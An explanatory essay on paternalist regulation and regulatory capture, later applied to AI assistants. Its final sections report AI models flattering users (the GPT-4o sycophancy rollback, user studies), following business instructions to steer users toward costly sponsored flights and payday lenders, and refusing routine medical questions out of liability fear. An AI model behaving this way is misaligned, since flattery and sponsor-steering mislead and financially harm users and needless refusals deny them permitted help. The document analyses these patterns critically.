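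A person's choice to use social media also depends on what her friends do. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American college students what they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students stayed on it. But students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave together. Such students might vote for a limit while using the app every day without contradicting themselves. They want to escape a trap much like the one in the game above, which isn't the same as resisting temptation. Parents may support age limits for a similar reason, since a child who is the only one without an account may lose touch with friends.

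Researchers could separate these motives by offering people a choice between a rule for everyone and the same rule only for those who sign up. Some countries already let people put themselves on a register that bars them from betting. A voter who wants protection only from her own temptation should be content with the register, unless she thinks she would never get around to joining or could easily evade it. A voter who still wants the general rule when the register is easy to join and hard to escape probably wants to restrict other people. Researchers could also ask smokers about a tobacco tax before it starts and again a year or two later. If even those who failed to quit came to approve of it, that would be good evidence that the tax served their own goals, although people also tend to get used to laws.

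An election result alone can't show what voters want, partly because people may vote to express their values. Schnellenbach and Schubert describe experiments in which participants did this more often when their own vote was less likely to be decisive. A person might vote against alcohol to show that she cares about families, yet choose differently if the decision were hers alone. Arye Hillman, an economist cited in their survey, warns that this can lead to policies that a majority supports but does not want. Even when many people sincerely want a law for themselves, it will bind contented drinkers or smokers too, so its supporters' motives don't determine whether it is fair.

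### How closely do politicians follow opinion?

Caplan's theory matters less if politicians ignore voters. Gilens and Page (2014) compared public opinion with what happened to 1,779 proposed policies in the United States between 1981 and 2002. After controlling for the preferences of affluent Americans and organized interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent influence. That seems to support Stigler over Caplan. But average and affluent Americans agreed on most of these questions, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. Lax and Phillips (2012) found that, across 39 policies, American states matched majority opinion only about half the time, though a state was more likely to have a policy if it was more popular there.

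Politicians respond more reliably when a policy makes many people angry at once. Cook County, which includes Chicago, introduced a soda tax in August 2017. Shoppers noticed it immediately on their receipts, polls showed heavy opposition, and the county board voted to repeal it in October. The drink industry had also advertised against the tax, so we can't tell how much of the anger would have arisen without the advertising. By contrast, a new coalition in New Zealand repealed the country's tobacco ban in 2024, before it took effect, although most New Zealanders seemed to support the ban. The incoming finance minister had said the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts.

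Schnellenbach and Schubert note that an election winner also has reason to drop a popular promise if keeping it would hurt voters enough to cost her the next election. Caplan would like politicians to use whatever "wiggle room" they have to correct voters' mistakes. But politicians can use the same freedom to ignore a majority that is right, and companies that oppose a popular tax will readily give them reasons to do so.

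## Are taxes, standards and bans captured less than nudges?

Some companies fight popular rules, but others lobby for them. This complicates the argument of critics such as Chater and Loewenstein, who think industry has used nudges to its own advantage and recommend binding rules instead. A rule that changes behavior more than a nudge usually also puts more money at stake, so companies have more reason to shape it.

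### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators economics, but many of them already knew it, and some industry representatives were afraid that he would get rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this by comparing such rules to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. A politician can please both groups while talking only about morals.

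In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the bootleggers care most about the details. They would not want a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want to limit competition without reducing drinking. His best example is a 1977 law that required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. Producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States also welcomed it, because power companies could no longer avoid the cost of scrubbers by buying cleaner coal from the West.

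Bootleggers are easy to overcount because almost any rule benefits some company. Yandle also counts the logging limits that protected the northern spotted owl. Those limits raised lumber prices and helped increase one timber company's quarterly profit by 81 percent. But they followed a series of court decisions, and the profit alone doesn't show that the company had sought them. A company that openly asks for a rule its rivals oppose is better evidence of bootlegging.

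### The 2009 tobacco law

In June 2009 President Obama signed a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate cigarettes. Health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had wanted this for years. Philip Morris USA, which sold about half of the country's cigarettes, also supported the law. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand.

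The critics were thinking mainly of the limits on new products and advertising. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market. To sell a newer product, a company had to convince the FDA that the product was substantially equivalent to an older one or that allowing it would protect public health. The law also restricted event sponsorship, branded merchandise and free samples. It would have limited most advertising to black text on a white background, but the courts struck that part down. Such limits hurt a small brand more than Marlboro, which smokers already knew.

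Companies other than Philip Morris also gained. The law banned cigarettes with fruit and candy flavors but exempted menthol, which protected Lorillard's main brand, Newport. In 2016 the FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes, almost none of which had been on sale in 2007. Small makers struggled to produce the studies the agency wanted, and the first e-cigarette it authorized, in 2021, belonged to R.J. Reynolds. The barrier helped large companies in general, including Reynolds, which had fought it. Sellers of illegal e-cigarettes also took a large share of the market.

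Health groups got much of what they wanted too, including a ban on describing cigarettes as "light" or "mild". Adult smoking fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 11 percent in 2023, although taxes and e-cigarettes probably contributed. The most serious charge against the law is that it protected cigarettes from less harmful competitors. How much that matters depends on how many smokers would have switched and how many teenagers would have started vaping, and researchers disagree about both.

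### Who benefits from efficient cars?

Fuel-economy standards show how an agency can use behavioral findings to justify a binding rule. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed stricter standards for new cars. Gayer and Viscusi (2012), in *Overriding Consumer Preferences with Energy Regulations*, examined how the agencies calculated the benefits. The agencies estimated how much fuel a more efficient car would save over its lifetime, converted the savings into today's money, and counted them as a benefit to the buyer.

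| Billions of dollars | NHTSA | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel savings | 416 | 444 |
| Value of extra driving | 9 | 71 |
| Time saved on refueling | 15 | 20 |
| Less carbon dioxide | 46 | 46 |
| Less of other pollutants | 13 | 8 |
| Energy security | 22 | 24 |
| **Total benefits** | **521** | **613** |
| **Total costs** | **177** | **192** |

Fuel savings, extra driving and saved time all go to the buyer, and they make up 85 percent of the benefits NHTSA estimated for its vehicle standards and 87 percent of those EPA estimated for its own. The remaining benefits cover less than half of the costs. But buyers could already get the fuel and time savings by choosing an efficient car. To explain why they didn't, the agencies suggested that buyers were shortsighted or paid too little attention to fuel. Gayer and Viscusi thought that buyers might instead care about acceleration, legroom or safety. NHTSA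 admitted that it had been "unable to reach a conclusive answer".

The agencies' explanation is harder to believe for heavy trucks. There, savings to buyers made up 86 percent of the claimed benefits, but most of the buyers were businesses with narrow profit margins and large fuel bills.

EPA had also just redesigned the fuel-economy label on new cars to correct many of the same mistakes, but it did not mention the label in its analysis of the standards. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, see this as support for Niskanen's view that agencies seek more authority. They argue that behavioral research could justify replacing some mandates with labels, but that agencies use it to add mandates. But Congress had ordered NHTSA to set fuel-economy standards, and a 2007 Supreme Court decision had put pressure on EPA to regulate greenhouse gases, so the agencies' weak argument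 about buyers doesn't prove that they were trying to expand their power.

### Measuring buyers' mistakes

Allcott and Sunstein (2015), in *Regulating Internalities*, reply that the large share of private savings proves nothing by itself. Any policy that saves gasoline will mostly benefit drivers, because they pay most of what gasoline costs society. The puzzle is why buyers would still come out ahead after paying for the better technology. In NHTSA's figures, they would gain at least $263 billion even if they bore all the costs.

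Researchers can measure how much buyers neglect fuel costs by looking at used car prices. When gasoline becomes more expensive, an efficient car should gain value relative to an inefficient one by about as much as the extra money it will save on fuel. One study that Allcott and Sunstein cite found that buyers took account of 76 percent of future fuel costs. Two others found figures closer to 100 percent.

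Suppose a more efficient version of a car costs $1,000 more and saves $3,000 in fuel. The agencies would count a $2,000 gain for its buyer. But someone who counts all the savings and still refuses the car must see some other drawback worth at least $2,000 to her, so forcing her to buy it can't help her. If she counts only 76 percent of the savings, she expects to save $2,280, and her refusal implies a drawback worth at least $1,280 to her. The standard then helps her by at most $720, which is the fuel savings she didn't count. The same reasoning applied to NHTSA's $416 billion in fuel savings limits buyers' net gain to about $100 billion.

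Gayer and Viscusi's alternative is also too simple. They remove the buyers' savings but keep the full cost of the technology, which would mean a loss of $1,000 in the example. But a buyer with no bias would still save fuel, so her loss could be zero or more. The example also assumes that carmakers had offered her the efficient version at cost. Allcott and Sunstein mention that a failure on the sellers' side, such as too little innovation, could give buyers a further gain.

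Later research has not settled how large the mistake is. *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* (Tsai 2026) reports that six studies cited by EPA found that buyers count between 16 and 101 percent of future fuel costs. If the buyer in the example counts 22 percent, one of these estimates, she expects to save only $660. She would refuse the efficient car even if it had no drawbacks, and a standard could give her the full $2,000.

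Appliance standards raise the same problem. The Department of Energy estimated that its 2011 rule on the main type of electric clothes dryer would save consumers $2.8 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent, but only $1 billion at 7 percent, which gives less weight to future savings. People also differ in how much they use an appliance. Someone who runs her air conditioner for one week a year may sensibly buy an inefficient model. In experiments with lightbulbs, some people still strongly preferred incandescent bulbs after learning what they would cost to run. Allcott and Sunstein generally favor a tax over a ban because a tax still lets people buy the inefficient product if they have a good reason to.

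### The same savings under another president

In February 2026 EPA repealed all of its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, announcing savings of more than $1.3 trillion and saying that the move "restores consumer choice". Its analysis, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), made some reasonable updates, since Congress had ended tax credits for electric cars and fewer people seemed interested in buying them. But two of its four scenarios counted only the first two and a half years of fuel costs, whereas in 2024, under President Biden, EPA had counted fuel savings over a vehicle's whole life.

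The result depended on the assumptions about fuel costs. Tsai reports that the repeal produced a net loss of $180 billion with lifetime fuel costs and the government's standard forecast of fuel prices, but a net gain of $790 billion with two and a half years of fuel costs. The EPA had considered "different estimates of consumer valuations of fuel savings", as a spokesperson quoted in the Daily Herald said, but its publicity used the favorable ones.

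According to *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), by the research organization Resources for the Future, EPA argued that the standards would push people into cars they disliked and that this cost would cancel out the later fuel savings. Resources for the Future used its own model of the car market to estimate the cost at $114 billion, compared with the $665 billion in savings that EPA left out. This estimate depends on how well the model captures buyers' tastes, but EPA did not estimate the cost directly.

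In the example, counting about a quarter of the fuel savings turns the buyer's $2,000 gain into a $250 loss. EPA relied partly on the study that put buyers' valuation of fuel savings at 22 percent, a finding originally presented as evidence that standards help buyers. The less attention buyers pay to fuel, the more they may gain from a standard, yet EPA used their inattention as a reason to count less of the gain. The 2024 analysis also had a weakness, because counting all the fuel savings can overlook real drawbacks of the cars. The evidence was uncertain enough to support either administration's method, but the change in method followed the change of president more closely than any change in the evidence.

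Yandle's theory also applies to deregulation. Dudley found in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that which moral arguments succeed can vary greatly between administrations. In 2026 the moral argument was consumer choice. Resources for the Future estimated that the repeal would raise carmakers' profits by $864 billion through 2050, leave consumers $170 billion worse off and cause $1.4 trillion in climate damage. Still, carmakers didn't get exactly what they wanted. Ford and Honda had asked for looser limits but supported keeping the legal finding behind them, because federal authority helped protect companies from conflicting state rules and lawsuits.

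### Should stronger rules require more caution?

In *Nudges, regulations, and behavioral public choice*, Johnson and Dana (2023) urge caution about strong rules, citing cases in which organized interests benefited from them. Until 1978, American airline regulation kept fares high by preventing price competition. Some states still require a "certificate of need" before anyone can build a hospital, which protects existing hospitals. Labor unions in Los Angeles campaigned for a higher minimum wage while seeking an exemption for companies with union workers.

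Most of these examples concern competition or wages, not people's mistakes about their own health or savings. They therefore show that binding rules can be captured, but not how often this happens to paternalist rules. Johnson and Dana also admit that researchers know relatively little about bias among officials and politicians, and they want psychologists to study these groups as closely as they have studied consumers.

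Chater and Loewenstein answer that people who are left alone are still influenced. Companies already use behavioral science to design slot machines and processed foods, they argue, and it would be dangerous if only one side of the market used it. They would also leave the balance between protection and freedom to democratic debate, "uninfluenced, as far as possible, by corporate lobbying". This is a good reply to someone who thinks markets are neutral, but it is weaker against Johnson and Dana, who doubt that governments can keep lobbying out.

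### Comparing the instruments

| | Who notices it? | What can companies gain? | How easily can governments reverse it? | Can people refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Most buyers, if the price rises | An exemption, or no tax at all | Easily, but they lose revenue | Yes, by paying it |
| Standard | Few buyers, since the cost is part of the price | Protection from new products and rivals | Slowly, through new rules and lawsuits | Only by keeping an old product or going without |
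| Ban | Everyone who wants the product | The customers of a banned rival | By repeal, although sellers may have closed | Not legally |
| Nudge | Often few people, especially with defaults | Usually little, but a lot if it directs money | Usually easily | Yes, if they notice and act |

Because people notice a tax, it is easier to block, as in Cook County, but harder to distort quietly. Few car buyers know how much a fuel-economy standard adds to the price, so a standard is easier to pass, and its details are left to people with money at stake. A default can be even less visible to the people it affects.

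A tax that applies equally to all sellers gives them little to lobby for except weakening or replacing it, as the invented soda lobby did, and Yandle could not think of a company that had lobbied for more taxes. Standards and bans can make companies money by keeping competitors out, as the tobacco law did. Most nudges are too weak to be worth much lobbying, but the choice of default pension funds is a clear exception because it determines where trillions of dollars go.

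The ability to reverse a rule is useful when the rule is bad, but it also gives opponents another chance to defeat a good one. Federal law generally forbids the Department of Energy to weaken an appliance standard once it is final, which protects good and bad standards alike. Governments can also leave a rule in place but stop enforcing it. In July 2025, for example, Congress cut the penalty for missing NHTSA's fuel-economy standards to zero.

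Being free to opt out does little for savers who stay in an expensive default fund out of inertia, and the company that manages the fund has no reason to tell them about a cheaper one. A driver can't opt out of a fuel-economy standard, but she may notice a bad one when her favorite car is no longer sold, and carmakers that lose sales have a reason to complain on her behalf.

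## How do revenue and reputation shape what AI assistants do?

The developers of AI assistants set defaults for very large numbers of people. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that its assistant, ChatGPT, has more than a billion weekly users. A small change in how readily ChatGPT agrees with people can therefore affect more of them than most laws do. OpenAI makes such changes several times a year while needing to earn money and avoid scandal.

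### How a developer sets an assistant's behavior

An assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers train the model further to make it useful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes new responses, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", including whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

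Developers also write down how the assistant should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, discourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Each conversation begins with system instructions, which users usually can't see. The developer writes some of them, and a business that builds its own assistant on the model, such as a travel site, can add more.

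| | What the developer decides | How money enters |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | Which responses to reward | Responses that users like may keep them paying |
| Written specification | What counts as good behavior | Business customers want some control over the assistant |
| System instructions | What the assistant should do in a particular product | A business can ask it to favor certain sellers |
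| Product design | Personality, memory, message limits and ads | Advertisers pay for space, and subscribers pay for extras |

### Why flattery pays

Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on her business plan, and that the developer scores two possible answers from 0 to 10. An honest answer gets 8 for accuracy and 5 for how much users like it. A flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If *w* is the weight that the developer gives to users' liking, the total scores are:

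Honest: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w*

Flattering: 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w*

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one if *w* is below one third. At 0.3 it scores 7.1 against 6.9, but at 0.4 it scores 6.8 against 7.2. A modest change in the weights can thus make training favor flattery, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering assistant.

Usage figures may seem to justify making an assistant more flattering. Before a launch, a developer typically runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Users who enjoy the flattery will rate the new version highly and use it more. If a business plan that the assistant praised fails a year later, the test will have ended too early to count the failure, and the user may not blame the assistant anyway.

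In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them.

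Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in the United States. The final version of the paper, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), includes a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. Some participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either backed or criticized them. Others discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant over eight rounds of chat. The table compares people who got a sycophantic response with people who got a critical one.

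| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

In the live chat, these changes were about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more, and in the live chat their stated likelihood of using it again was 13 percent higher. Neither a friendly tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI changed how people judged the quarrel.

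The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people humbler. In the live chat, the researchers couldn't know who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel surer. Participants said after a single chat whether they would use the assistant again, which is weak evidence about months of use.

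Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that agreement can mislead even a user who reasons well. If an assistant picks examples because they fit her hunch, and she takes them for a fair sample, she will grow more confident in the hunch. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all the numbers were even. To someone who guessed "increases by two", an agreeable assistant might offer 8-10-12, which fits both rules. Only 5.9 percent of people who worked with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random even numbers. People did no worse with an assistant instructed to praise its users than with the ordinary one, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the compliments.

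Not all users want flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from late 2025. Many users found the praise irritating, and some tested ChatGPT by feeding it bad ideas. But people who were isolated or coping with trauma often sought affirmation and said it helped. These users had noticed the flattery and could decide what to make of it, unlike users who mistake it for an honest opinion.

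### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the system instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

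OpenAI gave a longer account a few days later. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In the business plan example, *w* had gone up. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI followed the users' preference and later called this "the wrong call".

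OpenAI called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it. But a company has little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own experts. The story also fits the mechanism closely, since users' approval helped both to train the model and to get it released. The quick reversal shows that public embarrassment can correct a mistake that didn't show up in the usage figures. It worked because the flattery was obvious, and a milder version might have stayed.

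OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release. But when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored the old model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). One user quoted by Fortune (2026) wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

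OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). If the model was available only to subscribers, that figure understates its popularity among people who could choose it. The company said the protests had shaped its newer models, which let users pick a "Friendly" style and adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. User feedback continued to guide changes in tone, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

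The model users fought for also had a reputation for pleasing people, but it was not the update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Users may have missed its warmth, its readiness to agree, or both. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can separate the two, because a warm style alone did not distort people's judgment. It is less clear whether users would stay loyal to a warm assistant that often disagreed with them.

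### Advertising and subscriptions

A subscriber pays the same fee however much she uses the assistant. Suppose each message costs the company 1 cent to answer. If she goes from 500 messages a month to 1,000, the company makes $5 less. On a free plan where ads bring in 2 cents a message, the same increase makes the company $5 more. Advertising therefore rewards heavy use more directly. But the company also needs the subscriber to want to renew each month, so flattery can be profitable under both plans.

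Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model how a company without competitors would combine ads and subscriptions. It chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising of each plan. Users differ in how much they value quality, which the model measures by a number *θ* (theta) between 0 and 1. If the company improves a cheap plan, it can charge the people who use it more, but it also gives its best customers a reason to switch down. What it gains on balance from serving a user depends on her "virtual value":

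*v*(*θ*) = *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*)) / *f*(*θ*)

Here *F* is the share of users who value quality less than she does, and *f* is the density of users at her value. If users' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes 2*θ* − 1, which is negative for the half of users who value quality least. A company that sold only subscriptions would give those users nothing useful, but advertising revenue can make it worthwhile to serve them.

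People who pay to avoid ads can still lose from advertising. Suppose a user values the best plan at $30 a month and a middle plan, which costs $10, at $18. The middle plan would leave her $8 better off, so the company can charge at most $22 for the best one. Now suppose ads in the middle plan lower its value to her to $14, and its price falls to $8. It would then leave her only $6 better off, so the company can raise the price of the best plan to $24 without improving it.

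Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can serve consumers better than either no limit or a ban, because a ban removes the money that pays for free service. This result depends on the company having no rivals, since a competitor with a good ad-free plan would make it harder for the company to raise prices. The model also treats ads as a loss of quality that users can perceive and react to, so it leaves out steering they never notice.

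OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence the answers, although it uses the conversation to choose which ads to show. By the end of August, ads were earning $1 billion a year at an annualized rate. That rate rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annualized rates project revenue from a short period over a whole year, so a shopping spike inflates them.

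Even $3 billion a year in ad revenue is only about $3 for each of OpenAI's weekly users, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. OpenAI therefore has reason to earn more from ads and to turn free users into subscribers. Ji and colleagues report that Google also shows ads in its AI search summaries, Microsoft shows them in its Copilot assistant, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose ads in its other apps. Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

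### Do assistants favor sponsors over users?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to help customers on a flight-booking site. The system instructions encouraged the models to favor certain airlines but did not order them to. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well-off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. In another test the sponsors were predatory lenders, and GPT-5.1 recommended them 71 percent of the time.

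*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate dropped to 1 percent. Asking for a table is easy, but like other ways of opting out, it only helps people who suspect a problem. It also doesn't help someone in financial distress who needs to hear that a payday loan is a bad idea. Both OpenAI models promoted payday lenders to such a user in every one of 200 trials.

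The models in these tests were following a business's instructions, so the results don't show that developers trained them to favor sponsors. They also don't show how ChatGPT handles its own ads. But developers sell their models to businesses that may well write instructions like these.

People's responses to a persuasive assistant depend heavily on where the promotion appears. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalog. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

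| How people found and heard about the books | Share who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first but with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
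| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, but persuasion by the assistant during the conversation nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. The labels had no statistically significant effect on people's choices. People may not have lost much, because the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. When the researchers offered people $1 for their book, those who had talked to a persuasive assistant were about as likely to keep it as everyone else. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that none of these studies measured whether a purchase left the user better or worse off.

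These results suggest that keeping ads apart from answers protects users better than labeling does. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the assistant writes its answer first and advertisers then compete for marked spaces between the paragraphs. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) would instead let advertisers pay to strengthen the parts of a model that respond to their brand, so the answer itself favors it. The pricing accounts for damage to the answer's quality, but users would have no separate ad to recognize or skip. An advertiser who knew Salvi and colleagues' results would pay much more for influence over the answer, so OpenAI gives up revenue by keeping ads out of its answers.

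### Lawsuits and bad press

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The company responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

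Lawsuits make a developer pay for harm that it might otherwise ignore, but they can also make it too cautious. Suppose someone asks whether she can take two common medicines together. A good answer is worth $20 to her and has a one-in-100,000 chance of contributing to $1 million worth of harm. The expected harm is $10, so she is better off with an answer. The developer earns 2 cents from the conversation, a thousandth of what the answer is worth to her. If the harm would cost the developer even $10,000, a hundredth of the total, its expected loss is 10 cents, so it does better to refuse.

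Some of this caution has affected users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and "overly cautious or preachy responses". It had also begun to estimate users' ages so that it could restrict teenagers without restricting everyone. That could protect teenagers and help the company in court.

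Users' complaints about a safeguard don't prove that it mainly serves the company. Fortune reports that GPT-4o's admirers disliked the newer models partly because those models discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. A safeguard that annoys a lonely user may still be good for her. A safeguard more clearly protects the company when it leaves a user with the same problem and no help, as when an assistant refuses to answer a routine medical question and tells her to see a doctor she can't afford.

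Lawsuits do little to curb ordinary flattery. A family can sue over a death and use the transcript as evidence, but nobody sues because an assistant talked them out of apologizing. Fear of liability may therefore lead developers to build assistants that refuse too many medical questions but still side too readily with users in their quarrels.

### The developers' case

Developers can reply that much of their income depends on their assistants being accurate. A company that pays for a programming assistant wants code that works, and it will soon notice if the assistant praises broken code. OpenAI sells to businesses as well as consumers, and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has earned most of its revenue from businesses. Accuracy should therefore be worth more to them than to a company that earns revenue only from advertising. But the business that pays for an assistant is not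 always its user. In Wu and colleagues' test, for example, the business customer was a booking site that wanted travelers to buy expensive flights.

Competition also helps when users can tell that an assistant is flattering them. Some people in Noshin and colleagues' study put the same question to Claude or Gemini and found that ChatGPT had been flattering them, and they could easily have switched. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, people preferred the assistant that misled them, so competition for such users would make flattery worse.

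Developers have also made public promises. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and the next month Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. Companies have some reason to keep such promises, since breaking them would bring bad press. But they can change their minds, and Salvi and colleagues recall that the industry once called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". OpenAI defends its ads by saying they help pay for free access, which Ji and colleagues' model partly supports. A user who can't afford $20 a month may well prefer an assistant with ads to none, if the ads stay out of the answers.

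## Do AI companies prefer mild rules for their assistants?

A developer can drop a promise about its assistant when keeping it becomes expensive, so some lawmakers want binding rules. In September 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on "companion chatbots", which can maintain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the milder bill and vetoed the stricter one. If AI companies behaved like the food and alcohol companies that preferred pledges to taxes and price rules, we would expect them to have backed the milder bill and fought the stricter one.

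### California's choice in 2025

The milder bill, SB 243 by state senator Steve Padilla, mostly required companies to disclose information. They had to tell users that a chatbot was not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users. If they knew a user was a minor, they also had to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for at least $1,000.

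The bill was stronger in July, when it also required companies to take reasonable steps against emotional manipulation that keeps people using a chatbot, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) records that later amendments narrowed the duties, exempted certain products and removed audits by outside firms. TechNet, a technology trade association, later wrote that lawmakers had dropped the audits "following industry engagement". Several child-safety groups withdrew their support because they thought the late changes had ruined the bill, as CalMatters' *Regulate AI chatbots* reports. But the industry didn't get every exemption it might have wanted. Legislators kept general-purpose models like ChatGPT in the bill, as Padilla (2025) had urged in *Letter to Colleague SB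 243*.

The stricter bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of behavior such as encouraging self-harm, offering therapy without professional supervision, or having sexual conversations. The bill also covered excessive sycophancy, which it defined as putting validation of a user's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) shows that the Senate had already narrowed this bill too.

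Trade associations opposed both bills. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) were still on record against SB 243 on the day the Assembly passed it 59 to 1. They may have expected it to pass anyway and hoped to weaken it further, but they did not support it as an alternative to AB 1064.

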